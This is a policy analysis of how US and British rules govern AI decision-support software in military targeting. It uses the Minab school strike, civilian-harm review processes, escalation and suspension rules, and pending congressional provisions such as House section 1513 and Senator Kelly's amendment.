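| Australia's 2026 policy | An incident, or a move to a new stage of the system's life | Yes |
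| ICRC guide to Article 36 | A modification that alters what a weapon does | Disputed |
| Political Declaration | None in particular, but it recommends testing throughout a system's life | Yes, but not binding |

The ICRC has also advised militaries to re-test or suspend an AI system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legal compliance, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. This trigger is useful because it doesn't depend on a developer announcing a change. A run of rejected target nominations, for instance, can raise doubts.

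If Maven's developers released an update every week, finding 300 new, carefully checked cases each time would be impractical. A better rule would match the test to the type of change. A new button or a corrected spelling would need only an automatic test on a fixed set of old cases. A new ranking model, data source or theatre would require a test with real users before anyone relied on the output for strikes. The department already makes roughly this distinction for weapons.

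### Three reviews after a strike

Battle damage assessment is the process of judging how an attack affected the enemy. Analysts first look at the physical damage, such as whether an ammunition warehouse's roof has collapsed. They then judge whether the site can still function and whether the damage has weakened the wider system, in this case the enemy's ammunition supply. If the attack has not had the intended effect, they may recommend another strike. The assessment can fail to reveal that the target was wrong. If staff listed a school as a barracks before the strike, the first report can still describe it as a destroyed barracks.

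A civilian harm assessment asks whether the operation hurt civilians or damaged what they depend on. Under the US instruction on civilian harm, DoDI 3000.17 (December 2023), the standard for finding harm is "more likely than not", and assessors are required to consider information from outside the military, such as reports from relatives or monitoring groups. For example, satellite images would not show that a nurse at the clinic near the warehouse had lost an eye to flying glass, but a letter from the clinic might. A finding of harm does not imply fault, because a lawful strike can also injure civilians, but it can lead the military to acknowledge the harm or offer a payment.

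A formal investigation examines why something happened and who was responsible. A commander usually appoints an officer from outside the unit, who collects documents, takes statements and makes findings. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Minab inquiry was to include interviews with everyone from the planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike. A formal investigation takes months, whereas a first damage assessment may take hours. An investigator may ask what the software contributed, but no published rule appears to require that question in any of the three reviews.

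### What is left of the American civilian harm rules?

The 2023 instruction came out of a reform programme that the previous defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, began in 2022 after a series of mistaken strikes. It required military commands to prevent, assess and respond to civilian harm. A policy office at the Pentagon oversaw the work, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supplied expertise and collected lessons.

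The instruction's current status is uncertain. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) describes an impeachment resolution that accuses Hegseth of having moved to repeal the civilian-protection requirements before the school strike. That accusation does not establish that the requirements were repealed. Press reports in early 2025 said that the department planned to close both the policy office and the centre. Congress had written the centre into law, so a defence secretary can remove its staff and work but cannot abolish it.

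The U.S. Air Force added "Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response requirements" to its targeting publication on 1 May 2026. The phrase uses the title of the 2023 instruction, which suggests that the policy was still in force, at least on paper. This evidence is not conclusive, because doctrine takes a long time to write and the drafters were incorporating changes from joint doctrine that may be older. The publication is also only doctrine for one service, and it does not create a team to receive complaints from a town that American aircraft have bombed.

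The instruction is most likely still in force, but with far fewer people to carry it out. That matters because assessing civilian harm takes a lot of work. Someone has to answer a clinic's letter, find the strike that matches the date and place it gives, and ask for the video before a unit deletes it.

### What is established about the Minab strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. Trump initially blamed Iran. But Bellingcat, an open-source investigation group, authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile hitting next to the school, and ProPublica pointed out that only the United States was known to have Tomahawks in this war. By 11 March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had attributed the strike to an American "targeting error", according to *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026).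 Crust News reports that two missiles were used, and the Associated Press (2026) reports at least one.

The death toll is less certain, and the main figures come from Iran. Crust News reports the Minab prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The authorities had given a total of 168 in March, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). A CNN report carried by KEYT cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's figure is the most detailed and probably the best available, though it comes from a government at war with the country responsible. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, although the press often calls the school a girls' school.

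Old data is the best-supported explanation. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly used coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still treated the school as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound next door. Satellite images show that the school gained separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a play area was visible by 2017. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note. Investigators found that the note went unseen and that the systems involved were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

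This kind of error would not trigger a fresh review under most of the rules, which require one when the software, its data sources or its use changes. At Minab, the entry stayed the same for about ten years even though the building had changed. A useful rule would give each entry an expiry date, after which nobody could approve the target until an analyst had looked at a recent image.

### What part did AI play?

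The published accounts conflict. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They blame the analysts who build target lists years in advance, and say the compound was probably on a list Central Command had kept for decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and would normally have asked for software to compare old and new images if they had noticed anything odd. It's unclear whether anyone asked. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since even an internet search could have revealed the school.

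Seven months later, Bloomberg reported a different emphasis. According to Crust News's summary, the unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. None of this shows that Claude or Maven suggested the school as a target.

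Both accounts could be right. People may have left the entry uncorrected and then trusted software that repeated it in a tidy folder. "Overreliance" is also vague, since it might mean that officers accepted a ranking without checking it, that the headquarters had replaced a human check with an automated one, or only that planners moved too fast because the software allowed it. Former officials told Newsweek that the AI-supported systems largely did what their programmers intended, while people may have been unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). If so, testing the software alone would have found nothing wrong, which is a strong reason to test it with its users and at the speed of a real campaign.

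Albergotti's claim that AI could have prevented the strike is plausible but hard to assess. Software that compares images every month might well have detected a new wall and a playground. But the headquarters had such tools, and either nobody used them on this building or nobody acted on the result.

### What has the investigation published?

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final report. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. The formal investigation began in March, and its findings reached Central Command in April, according to KEYT's CNN report. In May Admiral Cooper called the inquiry complex and promised to publish the findings. In June some senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the results, according to the Associated Press' *Senators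 seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the nearly finished report until after the 3 November elections.

One official told CNN that the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, so the command needed to look further. But CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that, according to three sources, leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence behind the strike. That is hard to reconcile with the official's explanation, because such a review was the obvious way to trace an old intelligence failure.

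Outside investigators published their findings first. In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building, and it rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. Both that conclusion and the American leaks are consistent with US forces aiming at the building because an old database listed it as military, without knowing it was a school. The mission also said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department replied that the report was not credible. It would be hard to dismiss the experts as biased towards Iran's government, because they also accused it of crimes against humanity,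 according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

A complete log of the strike would have resolved several of the open questions within days. It would have shown whether Maven proposed the building or only stored a folder that people had opened years before, and whether the 2019 note could have appeared on anyone's screen. It would also have shown which image the last reviewer opened, how old it was, and whether anyone asked for a comparison with earlier images.

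The remedy depends on how the school became a target. If the software nominated it from the old entry, the department should re-test how Maven treats old data. If the school was already on a list compiled by people and the software only ranked it higher, it is more urgent to check the rest of the list, which may include other buildings that have changed since an analyst last looked. No log could settle whether ten years of neglect amounted to a crime, but the department could have started checking the list in March.

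## When must a decision be passed up, or the system stopped?

Under published American rules, a target goes to a higher authority mainly when a strike could harm many civilians or cause serious political trouble. None clearly requires this when the software's output is uncertain, its sources disagree or its data are old. British rules are more specific about systems. A senior official must approve a risky system, and staff must withdraw one that does not behave as intended. No published rule requires an automatic pause in the use of an AI-DSS after a strike that kills many civilians, although one critic has proposed such a rule.

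Different people decide whether to refer a target upwards, approve a risky system or suspend a faulty one. When a commander refers a target, the answer affects one strike. The officials who approve a risky system may never see a target folder. Suspending a faulty system affects every target it is handling, so suspending it too early or too late can do far more harm than one bad referral.

### How expected harm raises the level of approval

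The public can read the American method in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), but that edition is no longer current. A Joint Chiefs of Staff course syllabus (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, and the trade publication Defense Daily described an edition between the two as classified.

Under the 2015 method, analysts work through up to five levels. They first draw a hazard area around the target, large enough for almost any non-nuclear American weapon, and look for civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they stop. Otherwise they choose a more specific weapon and fuse, draw a smaller area and look again. Only the fifth level, which estimates casualties, can end in a final "high". The formula for each building is:

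expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending on the weapon, its fuse and how close the building is. Suppose the building next to the hypothetical warehouse has 10,000 square feet of floor space, half of it in the outer part of the hazard area, and 20 people work there during the day. The daytime estimate is 5 × 2 × 0.25 = 2.5, which the analyst rounds up to 3. At night the building is empty, so the estimate is 0.

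The analyst compares these numbers with a casualty cutoff for the operation. The defence secretary or the president sets the cutoff, and if they set none, the combatant commander may set one. With a cutoff of 2, the analyst would mark the warehouse "Night attack only" and the decision would stay with the commander. If the estimate were above 2 at all hours, the secretary or the president would have to approve the strike, unless they had delegated that power.

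The estimate therefore also determines who decides. If software counted 10 workers instead of 20, the daytime figure would be 1.25, rounded up to 2, and the commander could approve a daytime strike without asking anyone. The error would understate the harm and keep the decision from reaching the senior official who might have questioned it.

The department removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily, though rules of engagement could still contain one. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the publication that a cutoff forces people to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable before an operation. Some commanders had found that it blocked strikes they wanted. A cutoff can also look like permission for any strike below it, even though the duty of proportionality still applies.

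### No-strike entries and sensitive targets

Under the 2015 instruction, only the combatant commander or a designated representative could normally change the status of a place on the no-strike list, and the command had to record the time and the reason. So if the enemy moved ammunition into the clinic, the colonel with engagement authority for the warehouse could not normally delete the clinic's entry. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed exceptions when troops were taking fire from the place, or when intelligence confirmed its military use and the strike was urgent. Adding a place was easier, because a command could list an unverified one immediately to protect it.

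Some targets need higher approval even if the casualty estimate is low, for example because a strike might release toxic chemicals or have effects across a border. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) list the detailed approval procedure for these "sensitive" targets as secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long an approval takes or how often officials refuse one.

The 2015 instruction also warns against using the estimate as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. It does not limit self-defence.

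### Is doubt about the evidence a trigger in its own right?

No published text requires a commander to refer a target upwards because an AI-DSS gave it a low confidence score. The closest British provision is in JSP 936, where the UK Ministry of Defence advises that a relevant expert should make additional checks when AI supports important or risky decisions. That advice applies whatever the score.

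The closest rule on conflicting sources is a presumption in the department's Law of War Manual. Defence Connect's *Presumed civilian status added to US Law of War* explains that decision-makers must now presume a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. If one source shows rocket crates in the warehouse and another shows furniture, the commander has to weigh them, but the presumption doesn't require a second opinion from a superior.

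The 2015 damage method also stops if nobody has positively identified the target, but each combatant command sets its own identification requirements. This is a weak point, because the Joint Chiefs noted that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. The published thresholds deal in much more detail with how many civilians are near a target than with how certain its identification is.

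The rule on old images comes closest to a trigger for passing a decision up. Commands should use images no more than 90 days old for damage estimates, and the joint force commander may extend this to 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change. The 2009 edition allowed the extension without a commander's decision (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2009). An analyst who has no image from the last 90 days must tell the commander about the added risk, but the decision does not move to a higher level.

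The limit also applies only to images. According to a footnote in the 2015 edition, the limit sets no refresh standard for intelligence databases. Last week's images of the warehouse would meet it, and nobody would have to do anything about the four-year-old database entry.

A new rule for doubtful evidence should probably send the target back to analysts before referring it to a more senior officer, since a general usually knows no more about the building than the colonel does. If the colonel still wanted to strike without resolving the doubt, a more senior officer could then decide. Old or contradictory evidence would be a better trigger than a low confidence score, because a score may be high precisely because the software relied on an old entry. If such a rule caught one in ten of the roughly 340 daily targets in the Iran campaign, analysts would have about 34 to re-examine each day,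 which would take less than six hours at ten minutes each.

### Who approves a risky system in Britain?

Under JSP 936, every use of AI must have a risk rating that combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Critical risks, and apparently also severe ones, go to the second permanent under-secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation concerned, which may delegate the decision further.

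The UK Ministry of Defence bases referral to ministers on ethical risk even where a project's cost would not require it, so a cheap piece of software can need a minister's attention. This suits an AI decision support system, because a small change to a ranking model might cost very little but affect hundreds of strikes. Teams must also reassess a project's risk when changes to its scope or outputs suggest that the risk has changed.

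The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe a toolkit for rating risk. Teams start with a quick assessment that includes a five-question template. They bring in experts if the risk is medium or higher, and need more senior approval if it is high or very high.

The rating is weak because it measures residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A team could rate the warehouse software as moderate risk by assuming that human reviewers will catch its mistakes. If the reviewers catch only 30 percent of them, the rating is too low and the wrong official has approved the system. The ministry could reduce this problem by asking for evidence from exercises before a team counts human review as a safeguard.

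JSP 936 gives special attention to "AI in kinetic effects", which broadly means AI involved in physical attacks. It is unclear whether that includes software that only nominates a target. The sensible reading is that it does, because the purpose of nominating a target is to attack it.

### Who can switch off a faulty system?

The US "governable" principle, under which people must be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system, is mainly a requirement for designers. It doesn't specify who must use that ability, how bad the behaviour has to be, or who may turn the system back on.

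The British rule is firmer. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. When severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, they must also safely halt deployment or development until they can manage the risk. But the public text does not specify who gives the order in a headquarters at night. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook for practitioners that sets out routes for passing problems from development teams to senior project owners and the organisation's responsible AI officer, but a duty officer would need a much shorter route.

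Shutting down an entire AI-DSS can also remove safeguards. Staff can display the no-strike list on the same map they use to plan attacks, so if the whole platform goes down, they may lose warnings about protected sites such as clinics along with the faulty target nominations. A military should therefore be able to disable one tool, data source or type of target at a time, and should practise working without the disabled part.

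None of this helps if nobody reports the fault. Australia's policy includes reporting and reviews after incidents, and American personnel must report suspected violations of the law of war. But if an analyst notices in time that the software has labelled a school as a barracks, the strike doesn't happen, so there is no violation to report. No published American rule clearly requires the analyst to report that near miss, although doing so could help others find the same error in other target folders.

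### Should grave civilian harm trigger a pause?

In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Brian Hudson calls on Congress to require an automatic pause when credible evidence emerges that a strike has gravely harmed civilians. The military would have to stop using the AI system for similar missions for a time, let independent reviewers examine the data and how the strike was approved, and tell the public what part the system had played. Hudson borrows the idea from software engineering, where some companies stop releasing new features once a service has failed more often than an agreed limit. The pause would not imply that anyone had committed a crime.

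The main attraction of rules for passing up a decision or stopping the system is that they can take effect faster than policy reform. Army Times' *US revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes* (2023) reported that reviews of a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, and of the earlier battle for Raqqa found no codified policy on preventing civilian harm or dealing with its aftermath. The Pentagon's new instruction on civilian harm came more than four years after the Baghuz strike. Public accounts can take even longer, and the Department of War's annual casualty report (2026) still contained updates on operations in 2018.

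Commanders could object that a pause would endanger their own forces. Maven reportedly supported almost all the strikes in the Iran campaign, and the Minab school strike happened on the first day. Suspending the whole system that afternoon could have made it harder to find launchers about to fire at American bases or nearby cities. Staff would also have returned to slower methods they had largely stopped using, and might have made more mistakes. An enemy could also place civilians near a target to try to trigger a pause.

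This objection is strong against a total shutdown but much weaker against the limited pause that Hudson proposes. After Minab, the department could have suspended planned strikes that relied on old database entries for fixed sites, while continuing to use Maven against launchers. That would have addressed the suspected cause whether the software or a person had put the school on the list. Commanders could still override the pause against an imminent threat, provided they recorded the reason.

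The rule would also need to define "grave". If one strike in 500 counted as grave, a campaign of 340 strikes a day would trigger a new pause about every day and a half. If each review took two weeks, the suspension would never end. Congress could set a high threshold, require a first technical answer within days, and leave questions of blame to a longer investigation.

### An illustration: children near the warehouse

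In this invented example, a colonel has approved a strike on a warehouse for 22:40, when the building next door will be empty. At 22:28 a drone image shows six children beside the loading bay.

1. The drone operator calls a hold, as any analyst or crew member may. The crew stop the attack without waiting for the colonel to agree.
2. The duty officer sends the image to the colonel, the lawyer and the damage analyst, and tells them when the drone took it.
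3. The analyst adds the children to the estimate. They are in the open, so each counts in full, and the figure rises from 0 to 6.
4. The colonel may resume the attack only after a new image shows that the children have left and the lawyer has advised again. While they remain, the estimate is above the cutoff of 2, and only the defence secretary, the president or someone with delegated power may approve a strike.
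5. If nobody with authority answers before the aircraft runs short of fuel, it returns to base.
6. The duty officer checks whether the software had an earlier image of the children and missed them. If so, the duty officer reports the fault and suspends that detection tool, but keeps the map and the no-strike list running.
7. An official outside the unit may restore the tool after testers have run it on this image and similar ones.

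The recalculation in step 3 matters because the 2015 method leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can reasonably predict. Without it, the folder would still show the original estimate of 0 even though the children were standing outside.

Stopping the strike is much easier than resuming it, which makes sense for a building that will probably still be there tomorrow. For a launcher about to fire, the procedure would need a faster way to reach someone who could lift the hold. The children's presence may also mean that families have moved in, or that the warehouse never held ammunition, so the colonel should send the target back for validation before rescheduling the strike, even if the next image shows an empty yard.

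## Who writes these rules, and who can change them?

Officers and defence officials write most of the American rules on AI decision support. They could add a missing rule, such as an expiry date for old database entries, without a vote in Congress, and could remove it the same way. In 2026 the armed services committees of both chambers tried to put some of these rules into law through the annual defence bill. Negotiators released a joint text on 8 December, but it was not yet law, and whether it kept the provisions on AI in targeting is unconfirmed.

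### How joint doctrine changes

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (CJCSM 5120.01D, 2025) sets out the procedure for changing joint doctrine. A combatant command would follow it, for example, if it wanted to add an instruction to the joint targeting doctrine for staff to check the date of every database entry before they validate a target.

The command would send its proposal to the Joint Staff's doctrine division, which decides how big a change to make. A full revision nominally takes 300 days. The three lesser routes are a 100-day change, an urgent change and an administrative change. A "joint doctrine note" can fill a gap temporarily, but it is not approved doctrine.

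In a full revision, the division first circulates a plan for the new edition, and the other commands and services have 28 days to comment. A lead organisation, such as a service or a combatant command, then has 90 days to write the draft. The draft goes out for comment, a working group settles disputes, and the director of the Joint Staff directorate that sponsors the publication approves the final text. A publication at the level of the targeting doctrine doesn't need the signature of the Chairman or the defence secretary. The director of joint force development signs it on the Chairman's behalf and may delegate the signing to another general or admiral.

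Reviewers grade their comments as critical, major, substantive or administrative. A critical comment means that the reviewer's organisation will reject the text unless the drafters resolve the problem. In the senior round, a critical comment needs a memo from a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. Valid grounds include conflict with the law of war and omission of an operationally significant topic. A command could object on the second ground if a draft let software start actions without specifying which ones.

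The memo does not guarantee success. The working group usually decides by consensus, but any voting member can call a vote. The losing side can take a dispute as high as the Joint Chiefs. The voting members are the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the services and the National Guard Bureau. Combat support agencies can comment but normally have no vote. They include the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database reportedly supplied the coordinates for the Minab strike.

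In 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff stopped requiring colonels or civilians of equal rank to attend the working groups, so more junior people may now decide the wording. That year they also introduced "futures" chapters on expected developments. A sentence about AI in doctrine may therefore be a forecast, and this could be true of the passage in the April 2026 revision on AI that "initiates actions".

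The public has no part in this process. Reviewers need a department access card to comment online, and drafts stay on restricted websites. Other government agencies can comment, and foreign partners usually attend the planning conference. The sponsor then decides who may read the finished text. However, the manual encourages drafters to put sensitive material in an appendix, which would make the rest easier to release.

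### The Military Targeting Committee

Specialists also discuss targeting standards in the Military Targeting Committee, which works at three levels under a Joint Chiefs instruction of 7 August 2026 (CJCSI 5140.01D). Its voting members include partners from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Allies can therefore vote on the committee's advisory recommendations about American targeting.

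Its Targeting Automation Subcommittee is the natural place to discuss an AI-DSS, because it can convene groups on AI. Such a group could recommend that every targeting tool show the date of a database entry next to the target's name. But the subcommittee cannot direct resources or supersede existing policy processes. Others would have to put the recommendation into an instruction and pay the developers to change the screen.

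This arrangement lets the people who know how the tools fail meet without waiting for a new law. But a good recommendation can lead to no change, and outsiders would probably never learn that the subcommittee had made it.

### The House provision on decision support

The annual National Defense Authorization Act sets defence policy as well as spending limits, and Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. Rules that might fail as separate bills therefore have a better chance of passing as part of it. LawAI, a legal research organisation, calls it one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 already required a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on advanced AI. It also required a standard way of assessing the department's models.

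The most relevant proposal for 2027 is section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, first drafted in May. It would give the defence secretary one year to update the department's policies, including Directive 3000.09, to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The section lists operational planning, target development, weaponeering (matching weapons to targets) and engagement recommendations. The updated policies would clearly cover both the software that ranked the hypothetical warehouse ninth and a tool that suggested a bomb for it. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the proposal would be a "big change".

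The policies would have to sort systems into categories by factors such as their mission and the consequences of their use, and set rules for each category on approval, oversight and authorised use. They would also have to set requirements for auditability, testing, training, operator override and periodic review. Twice a year until the end of 2032, the secretary would tell Congress which systems and uses the department had reviewed, and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

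However, Section 1513 leaves almost all the content to the secretary. It requires "appropriate" auditability, so the department could decide that a record of the final approval was enough. It also calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after material changes to software, models or data, which could lead to careful re-testing or just a quick sign-off. The department would not have to suspend any existing programme in the meantime. Even so, the provision would close the gap in Directive 3000.09's scope, and the reports would give Congress its first regular list of such systems.

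Section 1512 of the same House package would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Section 1501 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

### Kelly's amendment and the Senate bills

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, proposed an amendment to the defence bill that would write human responsibility for the use of force into law. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) describes the amendment as codifying Directive 3000.09. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted it in June and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

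According to Arms Control Today, the committee's provision mostly follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and includes substantial parts of another by Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the provision into the base text. It would put the directive's senior review of autonomous weapons into law, require records of the data and logic used to select targets, and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. At the same time, the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

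Kelly's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), shows in more detail what he had in mind. Its general duty applies to any autonomous weapon or "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops, buys or operates, which would include an AI-DSS. Operators could report worries about a system's reliability without fear of reprisal. They would also take regular tests in identifying targets manually, so that they could work without the software.

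The bill's repository would fill a gap in American rules on near misses. Staff would have to report cases in which AI selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked it. An analyst who noticed that the software had labelled a school as a barracks would probably have to report it. Kelly wants the repository to be modelled on aviation safety reporting, where pilots report close calls so that others can learn from them.

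Other parts of the bill are weaker for advisory software. The independent certification before fielding covers only autonomous weapons. Kelly also qualified several duties, including the duty to let people intervene in or stop an attack, with the phrase "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that this duty does not apply to a weapon designed without a way to stop it. Small Wars Journal's judgement that the amendment would block the removal of people from the kill chain therefore seems too strong, especially since Directive 3000.09 itself allows weapons that attack without further human approval.

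The committee also gave much of the testing work to the Pentagon's operational test office. According to Arms Control Today, the Defense Department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The table shows each proposal's last confirmed position.

| Proposal | What it would do for an AI-DSS | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| House section 1513 | Require the department to write rules for it | In the May draft of the House bill; place in the negotiated text unconfirmed |
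| Senate committee provisions, including Kelly's | Require human judgement, records and incident reports | In the committee's bill; place in the negotiated text unconfirmed |
| Kelly's separate bill, S. 4682 | Much the same, with more detail | Sent to committee on 4 June; the committee used parts of it |
| Gillibrand's bill | Require senior approval and logging for targeting software | Introduced on 2 June; not law |
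| Schiff's bill, S. 4697 | Probably nothing, because it covers weapons | Sent to committee on 8 June; not law |

Senator Elissa Slotkin also introduced a bill on military AI. Each of these separate bills will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce any that lapsed.

The House committee approved its defence bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk, and the full House passed it on 22 July. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes the negotiated text as a product of that bill and the Senate bill "as reported" by the committee in June, so the full Senate seems never to have voted on its own version. Both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text and send it to the president.

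The earlier wording may not have survived. Zengerle (2026), in *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say*, reported on 9 December that negotiators had removed provisions to integrate the American and Israeli militaries more closely. A provision can also survive in a weaker form. The House draft had a section on "budget review and certification" for research, and its counterpart in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is called "budget review and guidance". A similar change to section 1513, from requiring rules to requesting a study, would matter a great deal.

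The negotiated bill also covers forests, water projects and the State Department. A provision on targeting software can become law in such a package because few members would reject the whole bill over it. For the same reason, most members will never vote on that provision by itself.

### Which route is fastest, most open and most durable?

| | Directive | Joint doctrine | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
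| Who approves it? | A senior defence official, usually the deputy secretary | A Joint Staff director, after review by commands and services | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber over a veto |
| How long does it take? | No fixed time; Trump allowed 90 days for the next version of 3000.09 | Nominally 300 days, or less for a partial change | About 200 days in 2026 from the House draft to the negotiated text |
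| Who can see drafts? | Mainly officials | Mainly military staff and other agencies | Everyone, for most committee and floor texts |
| Who can undo it? | The same official, a successor or a superior | The Joint Staff | Congress, by another act |

A statute is usually the slowest way to change the rules, and most bills outside the annual defence act never pass. The annual bill has a timetable that forces decisions. In 2026 congressional negotiators produced a text in less time than a full doctrine revision nominally takes, but section 1513 would then give the department another year to write the actual rules.

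Congress is also more open, although not completely. The Senate committee drafted its bill in closed sessions, and the final negotiations took place in private, but outsiders could read the House draft and object to it. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to both committees in June asking them to guarantee that service members have the final decision over the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Center for American Progress also tried to influence the bill with *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October. Nobody outside government could do this with the April targeting doctrine, because it became known only after officials had approved it.

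Even finished military rules can become public in unusual ways. The department keeps the 2018 joint targeting doctrine, *JP 3-60*, in its reading room for freedom-of-information requests. The 2016 standards on target development appeared online years after the Joint Chiefs wrote them, and the Pentagon was not sure how, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*.

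How long a rule lasts depends on politics as well as its legal form. The first version of Directive 3000.09 lasted ten years under three presidents, although any of them could have replaced it. The Biden administration's conditions on AI damage estimates lasted about 19 months before Trump revoked them. He could not have revoked a statute by signature alone, but a statute cannot guarantee money or staff, as the case of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shows.

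### Flexible policy or fixed law?

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date six months after its adoption. If developers released a new model every month, ten would appear during one full doctrine revision. A law that required a particular test for language models could soon force the department to keep running a useless test until Congress approved a better one. Bill Bender, the retired Air Force general, raised a related concern in Air & Space Forces Magazine that officials may be slow to loosen restrictions after the technology has improved. An officer might then have to use a worse tool to estimate harm to the clinic near the warehouse because the law still treated the better one as experimental.

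Supporters of a statute worry about changes in the other direction. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that directives can be "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" by the executive without congressional approval. The department cannot change Directive 3000.09 entirely quietly, because the defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days, but this requirement does not let Congress stop the change. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, interprets much of both chambers' bills as an attempt to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the firing of senior officers.

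The argument about speed is strong for technical standards but much weaker for basic duties. Kelly's bill defines an autonomous weapon in almost the same words as the 2012 directive, and people still find that definition usable after 14 years of rapid progress in AI. A rule that a named person must authorise each strike would not go out of date when a developer released a new model. Neither would a duty to record what the software recommended, or to tell Congress when the department weakens a safeguard.

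Congress could therefore put those duties into law and leave test methods, data formats and review times to the department. Michael Horowitz, who thinks the 2023 directive can adapt to new technology, told NOTUS that a law establishing the human's central place in decisions on force was a good example of where Congress could make a difference. Such a law could include an emergency waiver that expired after, say, 60 days unless the secretary renewed it and informed Congress. Section 1513 instead fixes the list of subjects and the reporting dates but leaves the basic duties to the secretary.

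A law on human judgement would leave some problems unaddressed. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. Kelly's separate bill would partly address that concern by creating a civilian harm office at the Pentagon.

### Britain as a contrast

In Britain, a law restraining the government needs a parliamentary majority, which the government usually controls. Ministers sit in Parliament and largely decide which bills it debates. A British counterpart of Kelly could propose an amendment on targeting software, but it would seldom pass if the government opposed it. There are also fewer chances to try, because Parliament passes a new armed forces act only about every five years, and those acts deal mainly with discipline and service life.

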